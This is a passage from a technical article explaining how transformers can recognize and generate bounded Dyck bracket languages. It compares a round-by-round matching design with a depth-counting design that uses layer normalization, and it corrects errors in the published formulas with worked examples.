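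To implement the formulas, Yao and colleagues build logical operations from the function max(0, x), the feed-forward network's usual nonlinearity:

- NOT x is max(0, 1 − x).
- The AND of r bits is max(0, x₁ + … + x_r − r + 1).
- The OR of r bits is max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − … − x_r)).

The construction compares two bracket types bit by bit. The printed formula joins the comparisons with OR, but it should use AND. With OR, the codes 00 and 01 would count as equal because their first bits agree.

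Chaining these operations requires a feed-forward network with several internal steps, but a standard one has a single set of intermediate units. A single set is enough to compute the matched bit if each unit tests for one type. For an opening bracket, the unit for type c counts the type and boundary bits at i and R that agree with c's code, then adds oᵢ − o_R − mᵢ. If a code has q bits, this sum reaches 2q + 1 only when both brackets have type c and all the other conditions hold. Subtracting 2q and setting negative results to zero gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. With k + 1 codes, counting the one for the start and end tokens, and two directions, the network needs 2k + 2 units, or 18 when k = 8.

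### The final check

In layer D + 1, a single head looks for the worst position in the string. Its query is again 1, its key is

eⱼ + 1 − mⱼ − 3bⱼ

and its value is the pair (eⱼ, mⱼ). The output at the last position is ¬e ∧ m, which the feed-forward network can compute as max(0, m − e).

A matched bracket has a key of 0, an unmatched bracket without an error has a key of 1, and an unmatched bracket with an error has a key of 2. If the string contains any unmatched bracket, the head copies (0, 0) or (1, 0), and the answer is "no". If all brackets are matched, it copies (0, 1), and the answer is "yes". Positions with equal keys have equal values, so ties don't affect the answer here either.

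The term −3bⱼ is the second repair. The printed key is eⱼ + 1 − mⱼ for every position, including the start and end tokens. These two tokens count as an opening and a closing bracket of the same type, and they match once everything between them has matched. A string with nesting depth exactly D uses all D rounds to match its brackets, which leaves no round for the tokens to match. They still have a key of 1 at the final check, so the network wrongly rejects the string. One more round would fix this and still reject deeper strings, but the network would then need D + 2 layers. Subtracting 3 avoids the extra layer by putting both tokens' keys below every bracket's key, so the head copies from the tokens only when the string is empty. In that case they matched each other in the first round, and the network correctly accepts.

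As printed, the two formulas together reject every valid string except the empty one. If the nesting depth is exactly D, the start and end tokens are still unmatched at the end. If the depth is lower, then in some round all the brackets have matched but the start and end tokens have not, and every opening bracket registers an error against the end token. These are small mistakes in how the network is written down, and the theorem holds once they are fixed.

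The complete repaired procedure is short:

```
repeat D times:
    for every position i at once:
        L = the j < i with the largest  j/n - m[j]
        R = the j > i with the largest  1 - j/n - m[j]
        p = R if o[i] == 1 else L
        facing = (m[i] == 0) and (o[i] != o[p])
        same = (t[i] == t[p]) and (b[i] == b[p])
        new_m[i] = m[i] or (facing and same)
        new_e[i] = e[i] or (facing and not same)
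    m, e = new_m, new_e

w = the j with the largest  e[j] + 1 - m[j] - 3*b[j]
accept if m[w] == 1 and e[w] == 0
```

### Three strings with D = 3

The string `([()]())` has nesting depth 3. For each position, the table shows the neighbour that the update uses, which is R for opening brackets and L for closing ones. Bold type marks a match.

| i | Symbol | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
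| 1 | start | `(` at 2 | `(` at 2 | `(` at 2 |
| 2 | `(` | `[` at 3 | `[` at 3 | **`)` at 9** |
| 3 | `[` | `(` at 4 | **`]` at 6** | matched |
| 4 | `(` | **`)` at 5** | matched | matched |
| 5 | `)` | **`(` at 4** | matched | matched |
| 6 | `]` | `)` at 5 | **`[` at 3** | matched |
| 7 | `(` | **`)` at 8** | matched | matched |
| 8 | `)` | **`(` at 7** | matched | matched |
| 9 | `)` | `)` at 8 | `]` at 6 | **`(` at 2** |
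| 10 | end | `)` at 9 | `)` at 9 | `)` at 9 |

Two pairs cancel in round one although they are in different parts of the string. A string of a million `()` pairs side by side would also need only one round. After round three, every bracket is matched and has a key of 0. The start and end tokens are unmatched, with a key of −2, so the final head copies (0, 1) from a bracket and the network accepts. With the printed key, the start and end tokens would score 1 and the network would reject the string.

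For the mismatched string `([)]`, with the start token at position 1, the first round gives:

| i | Symbol | Neighbour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `(` | `[` at 3 | no change |
| 3 | `[` | `)` at 4 | error |
| 4 | `)` | `[` at 3 | error |
| 5 | `]` | `)` at 4 | no change |

Rounds two and three change nothing, because the brackets at positions 3 and 4 remain each other's nearest unmatched neighbours and have different types. They also keep the outer two brackets from matching. The final keys are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the head copies (1, 0) and the network rejects.

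The string `([([])])` is valid but has nesting depth 4. Its innermost pair cancels in round one, the next pair in round two and the next in round three. The outermost pair is still unmatched after this final round. It has no error and a matched bit of 0. The final head copies (0, 0), so the network rejects.

A string nested too deeply fails only because the network has too few layers to finish cancelling its brackets. No part of the network measures nesting depth, and with one more round this string would pass. A network with spare layers would therefore have to leave them inactive to keep the limit at D.

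### Why the method is correct for every string

Each pair in a valid string has a level. A pair with nothing inside it has level 1, and any other pair has a level one higher than the highest level inside it. The highest level in the string therefore equals the string's nesting depth. We claim that round r cancels exactly the pairs of level r.

Suppose this holds for all earlier rounds, so that exactly the pairs below level r have cancelled when round r begins. (For r = 1, nothing has cancelled, as there are no pairs below level 1.) Every pair inside a level-r pair has a lower level, so it has already cancelled. The two brackets of the level-r pair are therefore each other's nearest unmatched neighbours. They have the same type because the string is valid, so they match.

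A pair of a higher level still has at least one unmatched pair inside it. The first unmatched bracket inside is an opening one, because a closing bracket would have its unmatched partner before it. The outer opening bracket therefore has an opening bracket as its right neighbour. Likewise, the outer closing bracket has a closing bracket as its left neighbour. So pairs of higher levels neither match nor produce errors in round r, which completes the induction. After D rounds, the network has matched all brackets of a valid string if its nesting depth is at most D, and has left at least one pair unmatched if it is deeper.

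We must also show that an invalid string cannot end up with all its brackets matched. Every match joins an opening bracket to a later closing bracket of the same type, so a fully matched string could be invalid only if two pairs crossed. Suppose two pairs cross, with the first at positions 2 and 4 and the second at positions 3 and 5. The first pair can match only after position 3 has matched, because position 3 lies between its brackets. Likewise, the second pair can match only after position 4 has matched. Each pair would have to match before the other, which is impossible. Therefore, if all brackets are matched, the pairs nest correctly and the string is valid.

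The second half of the proof does not use the error bit. A bracket with an error is never paired, so its matched bit stays 0 and the final check would reject the string anyway. Deleting the error bit is therefore the simplest way to make the first repair. The final key becomes 1 − mⱼ − 3bⱼ, and the answer is the matched bit that the head copies. The error bit does distinguish a type mismatch from a string that is nested too deeply, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't need that distinction.

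### Costs

Theorem 4.1 of Yao and colleagues gives the width as O(log k) numbers per layer and the precision as O(log n) bits. For k = 8, the nine stored entries are three type bits, the other five entries in the table and the constant 1. A standard transformer needs ten more entries in the same vector to hold the type, boundary and open/close bits that the heads fetch from both neighbours, for a width of 19. With D = 10, the network has 11 layers. The width and number of layers stay the same for longer strings, and only the position entry needs more bits.

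Summed over all layers, the transformer uses O(D log k) memory per symbol, the same order of growth as the memory vector in Hewitt and colleagues' recurrent network. But the transformer stores this much for every symbol in the string, while the recurrent network has only one such vector. Attention also compares all pairs of positions, so for 10,000 symbols each masked head computes about 50 million scores per layer, though it can compute them in parallel. A program with a stack needs 10,000 sequential steps.

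This design needs masks in both directions. An opening bracket has to get information from its right, so its vector may change when more symbols arrive. This is not a problem for a recognizer, because it has the whole string from the start. The construction uses D + 1 layers, but it does not show whether another recognizer could use fewer.

Yao and colleagues adapt the network to soft attention by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than n and rounding the resulting attention weights. The factor must be large because the two highest scores may differ by only 1/n. For n = 1,000, a factor of 4,600 puts about 99 percent of the attention weight on the correct position. Rounding removes the remaining 1 percent once the factor is large enough. A factor that depends on n conflicts with the requirement that the network's weights be the same for all lengths, unless the position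 encodings supply the factor.

### Generating with D layers

A generator does not need the final check because its prefix is assumed to be valid, so Yao and colleagues generate Dyck-(k,D) with D layers. They append a generation token to the prefix and compute the legal next symbols from the vector at that token.

The generation token acts as a closing bracket that matches any type. In each round, its left head finds the nearest unmatched position. If that position holds a closing bracket, some completed pair has not cancelled yet, so the token does nothing that round. If it holds an opening bracket, everything after that bracket has cancelled, so it is the most recent unclosed bracket. The token then stores the bracket's type, adds 1 to a counter and cancels the bracket. The token itself stays unmatched so that it can cancel and count the remaining unclosed brackets in later rounds. It must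 not count the start token.

After D rounds, the stored type and the counter c determine the output:

- Any opening bracket is legal if c is less than D.
- The closing bracket of the stored type is legal if c is above 0.
- The end of the string is legal if c is 0.

For the prefix `([()]` and D = 3, the inner parentheses cancel in round one and the square brackets in round two. In both rounds, the token's nearest unmatched neighbour is `]`. In round three it is the first `(`, so the token stores that bracket's type and sets c to 1. The legal next symbols are therefore `(`, `[` and `)`.

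D rounds are enough to count every unclosed bracket. Suppose the unclosed brackets are numbered from the outside, starting with 1. The completed pairs after bracket s, and before the next unclosed bracket if there is one, lie inside s brackets, so they have at most D − s levels and cancel within D − s rounds. If bracket s is the innermost unclosed bracket, only such pairs follow it, so the token cancels it by round D − s + 1. Otherwise, working outwards, bracket s + 1 and the completed pairs between the two are gone by round D − s, so the token can cancel bracket s by round D − s + 1. The outermost bracket, with s = 1, is therefore gone by round D. If the token has found no opening bracket by then, the prefix has none unclosed.

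The printed version also needs changes here. It tests whether the generation token has the same type as its neighbour, but the token should match every type. It also combines the stored type with the new one by AND, so the stored bits, which start at 0, would stay 0. The operation should be OR, applied only when the token finds its first opening bracket.

This generator also imposes a maximum length n. It adds i and n to the position encoding so that it can stop opening brackets when only enough positions remain to close those already open. Because it has heads that attend to the right, it must recompute the vectors for the whole prefix after each new symbol. Language models that use only future masking avoid this, since later symbols cannot change vectors already computed.

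### A smaller version for one bracket type

In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues simplify the construction for Dyck-(1,2), which has one bracket type and a maximum nesting depth of 2. Each position stores five numbers. The first is +1 for `(` and −1 for `)`. The second is an "active" bit, which is 1 until the bracket is matched and 0 afterwards, the reverse of the matched bit. The third and fourth are scratch space for the neighbours' values, and the fifth is i/n. The construction uses no type bits, error bits, start tokens or end tokens.

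In the first round, every bracket is still active, so its nearest active neighbours are the adjacent symbols. This round therefore needs no matched bits, and with strict masks, i/n alone is enough to find those neighbours. For `(())(()())`, the first round cancels three pairs and leaves `()()`, which the second round cancels.

The printed score for the second round is j/n − (aⱼ − 1), where aⱼ is the active bit. This adds 1 to the score of every matched bracket when it should subtract 1. For example, at the last bracket of `(())(()())`, the left head should attend to the `(` at position 5. The printed formula gives that position a score of 0.5 and the matched bracket at position 9 a score of 1.9. The head therefore copies from position 9, the last bracket stays active, and the network rejects a valid string. Reversing the sign to get j/n + (aⱼ − 1) lowers the score of position 9 to −0.1, so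 the head attends to position 5.

Without start and end tokens, a head may find no active bracket on one side. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026), which verifies this construction by representing its components as standard building blocks, uses the value 0 for a missing neighbour. A hard-attention head cannot return 0 by itself when its mask allows any positions, because it has to copy from one of them. With the corrected score, it copies from the nearest matched bracket, which is harmless. If everything to the left of an active `)` has matched, the symbol just before it must be another `)`, and two closing brackets never trigger an update. Only the two ends of the string need a special value, because a mask there leaves nothing to copy from.

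Both constructions accept a string exactly when all active bits are 0 after the second round. Yang and colleagues compare this test to the one in their counting network for Dyck-1, which a network with fixed parameters cannot carry out at every length. A third layer like that of Yao and colleagues avoids this problem. Its hard-attention head uses the active bit as its score, so it copies a 1 if any active bit is 1 and a 0 otherwise, and the answer is exact at every length. The total is again D + 1 layers.

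For k bracket types and nesting depth D, Yang and colleagues repeat the second round's operation and replace ±1 with an integer between −k and k. Its sign indicates whether the bracket opens or closes, and its absolute value gives the type. A match is then an opening bracket followed by a closing bracket, where the two codes sum to zero. One number replaces all the type bits, so the width no longer grows with k, but that number needs about log₂ k bits of precision. Their 2026 journal version includes numpy code for each construction, with tests.

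## Building a recognizer with a fixed number of layers

The matching design needs D + 1 layers because each layer cancels only one level of nesting. Yao and colleagues also give a design whose number of layers does not depend on D. Its first layer counts the open brackets at each position, and its second layer uses the counts to find the bracket that must be closed next. These two layers are enough to generate Dyck-(k,D), and recognizing it takes a third.

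### Depth identifies the bracket to close

As before, a symbol's depth d is the number of brackets open just after it, so an opening bracket counts itself and a closing bracket does not count the pair it closes. If a valid prefix ends at depth d ≥ 1, the top of the stack is the most recent opening bracket with depth d.

To see why, let j be the position of that bracket. If the depth had dropped below d after j, a later opening bracket would have brought it back up to d, and j would not be the most recent opening bracket with depth d. So the bracket at j is still open. It is the d-th of d open brackets, so it is on top.

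After `([]`, for example, one bracket is open. The nearest opening bracket is `[`, but it has depth 2. The nearest one with depth 1 is `(`, so `)` is the only legal closing bracket.

### Layer one averages the brackets

Each position stores its type bits, the open/close bit oᵢ, the position i/n, a constant 1, and a start bit, which is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. The network has no matched bits.

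The counting head averages +1 and −1 over the prefix to get d/i, like the first layer of the averaging network for Dyck-1. The start token has the value 0. Softmax handles this step exactly, because all the scores are equal. (The printed value is 2oᵢ − 1, which also counts the start token as an opening bracket and makes every depth one too high. Subtracting the start bit corrects this.)

The network cannot compare depths using d/i directly, because one open bracket at position 2 and two open brackets at position 4 both give 1/2. Attention scores are also products, so a larger key gets a higher score even when a smaller key equals the query. For example, a query of 0.5 scores higher with a key of 0.9 than with a key of 0.5.

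To recover d, the network also needs 1/i. A second head with equal scores can average the start bit, which gives exactly 1/i because only one of the i positions contributes. A network without a start token can use an extra layer to mark position 1 first. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this. A head averages the alternating values +1, −1, +1 and so on, which gives 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 at every later one. A feed-forward network can then output 1 at the first position and 0 at the others.

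### Layer normalization removes the position

From d/i and 1/i, the first matrix of the feed-forward network computes two numbers and their negatives:

(D + 2 − d)/i, d/i, −(D + 2 − d)/i, −d/i

The four numbers have mean zero, so layer normalization only divides them by their standard deviation. This cancels the factor 1/i, which appears in all four numbers and in the standard deviation. A fixed rescaling and the function max(0, x) then give a unit vector in the direction (D + 2 − d, d).

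When D = 2 and d = 1, the first two numbers at position 4 are 0.75 and 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.559. At position 1,000, they are 0.003 and 0.001, and the standard deviation is 0.00224. Both positions end up with the vector (0.949, 0.316). At position 1,000, the division magnifies the numbers about 450 times. Because this factor keeps growing with i, Hahn's O(1/n) bound on the effect of a single symbol does not apply.

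For D = 2, the four directions are:

| d | (4 − d, d) | Unit vector | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.949, 0.316) | 18.4° |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (0.707, 0.707) | 45° |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (0.316, 0.949) | 71.6° |

A valid prefix never reaches depth 3, but the construction reserves a direction for D + 1. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 only if the depths are the same:

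| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.316 |
| d = 1 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.894 | 0.600 |
| d = 2 | 0.707 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.894 |
| d = 3 | 0.316 | 0.600 | 0.894 | 1 |

For any D, depths 0 and 1 are the hardest to tell apart, with an angle of arctan(1/(D + 1)) between their vectors. Yao and colleagues show that the dot product of the vectors for two different depths is below 1 − 1/(10D²). For D = 2 this bound is 0.975, and the largest value in the table is 0.949.

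Later constructions use a variant of this step called the "layer-norm hash". In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal normalize (x, 1, −x, −1), which works for any number x, with no upper limit, but leaves a smaller gap. For whole numbers from 0 to T, *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a guaranteed gap of 1/(4(T² + 1)²), which shrinks like 1/T⁴. The directions (x, 1) get closer together as x grows, while Yao and colleagues spread theirs over the whole quarter circle. With D = 10, the smallest gap between their vectors is about 0.004, compared with about 0.00004 for the hash of the same depths, 0 to 11.

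Yao and colleagues' network applies normalization inside the feed-forward block, right after the first matrix, as Hayakawa and Sato (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*. That matrix can set every entry except the hash to zero, so the type bits and the position do not affect the standard deviation. Standard transformers instead normalize the whole vector before or after each block. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues warn that the other entries would then rescale the hash by a factor that may differ between positions. They fix this by adding a matrix before the normalization.

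The unusual placement does not seem to harm ordinary language models much. Hayakawa and Sato trained four models with 124 million parameters on each of two text collections, one run per model, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Normalization | WikiText-103 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| After each block | 19.11 | 20.82 |
| Before each block | 19.44 | 20.83 |
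| Inside the feed-forward network | 19.17 | 21.32 |
| None | 21.25 | 22.72 |

The placement of normalization may matter more for brackets. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that in tests of 100 small two-layer transformers trained on a bounded Dyck language, normalizing after each block helped with strings longer than those in training. This does not show that the networks learned to count depth the way Yao and colleagues' construction does.

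### Layer two looks up the top of the stack

Write vᵢ for the depth vector at position i. The lookup head in layer two uses the query (20D²·vᵢ, 1, 2) and the key (vⱼ, j/n, oⱼ), so the score that position i gives to position j is

20D²·(vᵢ · vⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

The head can attend to position i and all earlier positions. The first term raises the score of positions with the same depth, the last term raises the score of opening brackets, and j/n raises the score of more recent positions. A mismatch in depth lowers the dot product by at least 1/(10D²), which the factor 20D² scales to a drop of at least 2 in the score. The position term is at most 1, so it cannot offset this drop.

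For D = 2 the factor is 80, which gives these scores:

| Position j holds | Score |
|---|---|
| an opening bracket with the right depth | 82 + j/n |
| an opening bracket with the wrong depth | at most 77.9 + j/n |
| a closing bracket with the right depth | 80 + j/n |

Every correct candidate scores above 82, and every other position scores at most 81. If several opening brackets have the right depth, the latest one scores highest because of the j/n term. At depth 0 no opening bracket qualifies, and the head copies from the start token, which has oⱼ = 1.

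With D = 10, the factor is 2,000. A larger D therefore requires larger weights and finer distinctions between depth vectors, but no more layers.

Yao and colleagues state their theorem for soft attention but describe the lookup head as a hard-attention head. Yang and colleagues therefore list the construction under averaging hard attention, which can do both the counting and the lookup. Soft attention needs much larger score gaps for the lookup, because two brackets with the same depth may differ by only 2/n.

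The second feed-forward network applies the same rules as the matching generator, with d as the counter and the copied type as the stored type. A copy from the start token means that d is 0 and the string may end. The network tests whether d is less than D by comparing an entry of vᵢ with a fixed threshold. For D = 2, the first entry is at least 0.949 if another bracket may open and 0.707 if the prefix is at its depth limit. As in the matching generator, a further rule keeps the string within the maximum length n.

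An output matrix converts the ⌈log₂ k⌉ copied type bits into scores for all k closing brackets. With k = 8, the network outputs the three type bits and their complements, and each closing bracket's row in the matrix contains its own type bits and their complements. The correct bracket scores 3, one point for each matching bit, and any other bracket scores at most 2. Multiplying all output scores by a constant such as 10 makes the illegal symbols improbable enough to satisfy the definition of generation.

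For k = 8, the network has width 15: three type bits, the open/close bit, the start bit, the position, the constant, d/i, 1/i, the two entries of the depth vector, and four entries for the copied type and start bit.

### One string through both layers

The example string `([])[]`, with D = 2, occupies n = 8 positions, including a start token and an end token. The table shows what the network computes after reading each symbol.

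| i | Symbol | d/i | d | Copies from | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0 | 0 | start | `(`, `[`, end |
| 2 | `(` | 1/2 | 1 | `(` at 2 | `(`, `[`, `)` |
| 3 | `[` | 2/3 | 2 | `[` at 3 | `]` |
| 4 | `]` | 1/4 | 1 | `(` at 2 | `(`, `[`, `)` |
| 5 | `)` | 0 | 0 | start | `(`, `[`, end |
| 6 | `[` | 1/6 | 1 | `[` at 6 | `(`, `[`, `]` |
| 7 | `]` | 0 | 0 | start | `(`, `[`, end |

Positions 4 and 6 both have depth 1 but copy from different brackets. Their scores are:

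| j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` | `[` |
| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score from position 4 | 78.02 | **82.25** | 73.93 | 80.50 | hidden | hidden |
| Score from position 6 | 78.02 | 82.25 | 73.93 | 80.50 | 76.52 | **82.75** |

From position 4, the `[` at position 3 is closer but has the wrong depth, and position 4 itself has the right depth but holds a closing bracket. From position 6, the opening brackets at positions 2 and 6 both have the right depth, and position 6 scores half a point higher because it is later. An ordinary softmax over these scores would give position 6 only 58 percent of the weight and position 2 35 percent, so the head would mix the two bracket types.

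The small constant that software adds to the variance in layer normalization can outweigh the position term. It makes depth vectors slightly too short, and the effect grows with i. Suppose the constant is 10⁻⁵ and a string consists of `(` followed by a long series of two-symbol pairs, so that many opening brackets have depth 2. Beyond a length of about 70, the later brackets lose more from their shorter vectors than they gain from j/n, so the head copies from an earlier bracket, which may have a different type. Multiplying the four numbers by 1,000 before normalizing raises this length to about 70,000, but no fixed multiplier works for every length, so the construction is exact only if the constant is zero.

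### Recognition takes a third layer

A string belongs to Dyck-(k,D) if each symbol is legal after the ones before it and the string ends at depth 0. The two-layer network computes the legal symbols after every prefix, so an outside program could compare each prediction with the symbol that follows and accept if none fails. A recognizer has to make these comparisons itself and combine them into a single answer. Yao and colleagues' Corollary B.2 does this with three layers. (Its printed statement says "generate", but the corollary and its proof are about recognition.)

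The recognizer first has to detect depths outside the range from 0 to D. Its first feed-forward network adds 1 to the depth and clips the result:

c/i = max(0, (d + 1)/i) − max(0, (d − D − 1)/i)

This formula is equivalent to the three steps in the paper, but shorter. It gives c = 0 for negative depths, c = d + 1 for depths from 0 to D, and c = D + 2 for depths above D. Normalizing (D + 2 − c, c)/i produces a depth vector as before. For D = 2, the legal depths 0, 1 and 2 now have the directions (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). A bracket that closes nothing gets (1, 0), and a bracket nested too deeply gets (0, 1), so the network sets an error bit if either entry of the vector is zero. The smallest nonzero entry is 0.316 for D = 2 and does not depend on i, so the test has a fixed margin.

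In layer two, the generator attends to the bracket that should close next, but in the recognizer each closing bracket must attend to the opening bracket it has just closed. That bracket's depth is one higher than the current depth d, so the query must contain the vector for d + 1. The first feed-forward network can compute this vector because there is only a fixed number of depth vectors. If the copied bracket's type differs from the closing bracket's, the closing bracket's error bit is set.

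The printed proof contains two small errors here. It describes the partner as a position that has the right depth or holds an opening bracket, but both conditions must hold. It also uses a sine in the second component of the query vector, which should be a cosine.

In `([)]`, the bracket `)` leaves one bracket open, so its query is for depth 2. The head copies from `[`, the types differ, and the network sets an error bit. The final `]` has a query for depth 1, so the head copies from `(`, and the mismatch produces a second error.

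Each error is now recorded at the position where it occurred, but the answer has to come from the last position. The lookup in layer two cannot collect the errors because that layer compares types only afterwards, in its feed-forward network. Layer three therefore uses one more head, which works like the final check in the matching design and copies a 1 if any position has an error. The last position accepts if it receives a 0 and its own depth is 0. The depth condition rules out brackets that never close.

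```
layer 1, at every position i:
    c    = depth up to i, plus 1, clipped to 0 ... D+2
    v[i] = unit vector in the direction (D+2-c, c)
    u[i] = the vector v for a depth one higher
    e[i] = 1 if either entry of v[i] is 0, else 0

layer 2, at every closing bracket i:
    j = the j <= i with the largest
        20*D*D * dot(u[i], v[j]) + j/n + 2*o[j]
    if j is the start token or its type differs: e[i] = 1

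layer 3, at the last position:
    accept if the depth is 0 and no e[j] is 1
```

After the first error, the lookup may return the wrong bracket. Hayakawa and Sato observe the same limit in their recognizer, where each check is reliable only if everything before it is valid. This is enough to reject every invalid string, because the first error follows a valid prefix, so the network detects it, and later checks cannot remove an error bit. A valid string has no errors, so all its checks are correct.

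### Removing the limit on nesting

Yao and colleagues extend the two-layer generator to Dyck-k, which has no limit on nesting, by replacing D with n in the depth vectors. A prefix of n symbols has at most n open brackets, so the vector (n + 2 − d, d) has a different direction for each possible depth d.

This version needs the length n as an input because the weights must be the same for every length. The position encoding contains i/n³, i/n and n, and the first layer has extra heads to compute 1/i and n/i. As printed, these heads give every position the same value, so they output 1 and n instead. They work if the value at the start token is 1 for the first head and n for the second, and the value everywhere else is 0.

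The differences between depths are now much smaller. For n = 1,000, the dot product for depths 0 and 1 is only about 5·10⁻⁷ below 1, and in general the gap is guaranteed to be at least 1/(10n²). The term that favours recent brackets must not outweigh this gap, so it shrinks from j/n to j/n³. For n = 1,000, the scores of two neighbouring candidates may then differ by only 2·10⁻⁹. Representing such small differences takes about 30 bits, which is still O(log n).

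A feed-forward network with fixed weights cannot test whether two depths are equal if they may differ by as little as 1/n². Yao and colleagues use layer normalization again. To test whether a exceeds b, they compute

x = max(0, a − b) and y = max(0, 1/n² − x)

If a = b, the pair (x, y) is (0, 1/n²). If a exceeds b by at least 1/n², the pair is (x, 0). Normalizing turns these pairs into (0, 1) and (1, 0), which any later step can distinguish. A second pair tests whether b exceeds a.

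This construction does not contradict Hahn's impossibility proof for hard attention, because the counting head averages over positions and planted symbols cannot draw all of its attention. The soft-attention bound does not apply either, because normalization magnifies differences of 1/n² to a constant size and the input n has no upper limit.

Yao and colleagues prove this extension only for generation. Hayakawa and Sato prove that a transformer with future masking, a start token and no position encoding can recognize Dyck-k with five layers and generate it with three, again with width O(log k). The first layer of their recognizer computes position information from the start token. The second and third compute d and d + 1, the fourth compares each closing bracket with its partner, and the fifth collects the results. Without a start token, their construction needs nine layers and is guaranteed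 to be correct only with probability at least 1 − 1/k, because its replacement for the token requires the first two symbols to differ.

Their generator also meets the stricter standard of approximating, as closely as desired, any chosen probabilities for opening a bracket, closing one and ending the string. But they assume real numbers with infinite precision and leave open whether a network with ordinary floating-point numbers could do the same. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find their own unbounded version.

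### Choosing between the two designs

| | Matching brackets in rounds | Counting depth |
|---|---|---|
| Layers to recognize Dyck-(k,D) | D + 1 | 3 |
| Layers to generate Dyck-(k,D) | D | 2 |
| Width | O(log k) | O(log k) |
| Numbers stored per symbol, all layers | O(D log k) | O(log k) |
| Precision | O(log n) bits | O(log n) bits |
| Attention | hard | averaging hard, or sharpened soft |
| Masks | future and past | future only |
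| Layer normalization | not needed | essential, with no added constant |
| Unlimited nesting | impossible | possible if the network receives n |

Counting uses fewer layers than matching only when D is at least 3. For recognition, counting needs three layers at any depth, while matching needs D + 1, which is two layers at D = 1, three at D = 2 and 11 at D = 10. The threshold is the same for generation, where matching needs D layers and counting needs two.

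For a language model that writes one symbol at a time, counting is the better choice even when D is small. It uses only future masking, so unlike the matching generator, it does not have to recompute the whole prefix after each symbol. In recognition, future masking also lets the network output after each symbol whether the string is valid so far, provided that every position collects the errors before it in layer three.

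Matching is the better choice for a network with only hard attention, because such a network cannot average. It is also easier to make exact, because it stores only bits apart from the position and does not depend on how the software implements layer normalization. The counting design has to recover a whole-number depth from d/i, where neighbouring depths differ by only 1/i, so a rounding error in the first layer can make the second layer attend to the wrong bracket.

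## Choosing position information, masking and precision

Both designs so far store each symbol's position as i/n, which takes about log₂ n bits. The matching design can do without it. With strict masks and the right rule for ties, hard-attention heads find the nearest unmatched bracket without position numbers, and every number the network stores can be a single bit. But small changes to these choices can make the task impossible, however many layers the network has. For Dyck-(1,2), the results are:

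| Attention | Masks | Position encoding | Precision | Layers to recognize Dyck-(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | strict, both directions | none | fixed | 3 |
| Hard | not strict | none | any | no number is enough |
| Soft | strict, future only | none | fixed | no number is enough |
| Averaging hard, with layer normalization | future only | i/n | O(log n) bits | 3 |

The last row is the counting design.

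### A Boolean program without position numbers

In their paper on masked hard attention, Yang and colleagues write the matching design as a program in B-RASP. This is a Boolean version of RASP, a language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 for programming with a transformer's basic operations. Its only data are true-or-false values, one per position. With the variables renamed, the program for Dyck-(1,2) is:

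```
prev[i]  = the nearest j < i holds "("
next[i]  = the nearest j > i holds ")"
pair[i]  = (i holds "(" and next[i]) or (i holds ")" and prev[i])
left[i]  = the nearest j < i with pair[j] = 0 holds "("
right[i] = the nearest j > i with pair[j] = 0 holds ")"
ok[i]    = pair[i] or (i holds "(" and right[i])
                   or (i holds ")" and left[i])
accept if no position j has ok[j] = 0
```

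If there is no such j, the values of `prev`, `next`, `left` and `right` are 0. On the string `(()())`, the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| prev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| next | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
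| ok | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two lines check the adjacent symbols. Position 6 has `)` before it and nothing after it, so both values are 0. The third line marks the adjacent pairs at positions 2 and 3 and positions 4 and 5. The next two lines skip the marked positions. From position 6, the nearest unmarked position to the left is position 1, which holds `(`, so `left` is 1. The sixth line accepts position 6 as the partner of position 1. Every position has `ok` = 1, so the program accepts.

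On `((()))`, which has nesting depth 3, the third line marks only positions 3 and 4. The nearest unmarked position to the right of position 1 is position 2, another opening bracket, so position 1 has `ok` = 0 and the program rejects.

Attention heads can find the nearest position without position numbers by using masking and a tie-breaking rule. For `prev`, all positions get the same score, strict future masking hides position i and everything after it, and the head breaks ties to the right, so it copies from position i − 1. For `left`, unmarked positions score 1 and marked ones score 0, and the same tie rule selects the latest unmarked position. The heads for `next` and `right` use strict past masking and break ties to the left. Almost all scores tie in this version, while the version with i/n did not allow any ties.

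A head must copy from some position even when every visible position is marked. At position 3 of `()()`, for example, the head for `left` copies from position 2, which has a score of 0. Yang and colleagues handle this by building the default into the copied value. If that value is "unmarked and holds `(`", a marked position always supplies 0, which is the correct answer.

The number of layers depends on how one translates the program. The simplest translation in the paper uses one head per layer and two layers for each attention operation. This program has five such operations, so they alone take ten layers. A second translation runs independent operations side by side in several heads. It computes `prev` and `next` in the first layer, `left` and `right` in the second and the final check in the third, which gives the same D + 1 layers as before. Each additional level of nesting adds another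 `left` and `right` step, and each additional bracket type needs a separate test.

Every stored value is 0 or 1, so the precision does not grow with the string. More generally, Yang and colleagues prove that any network of this kind can produce only finitely many different vectors, whatever its weights. With one head per layer and an alphabet of s symbols, there are at most

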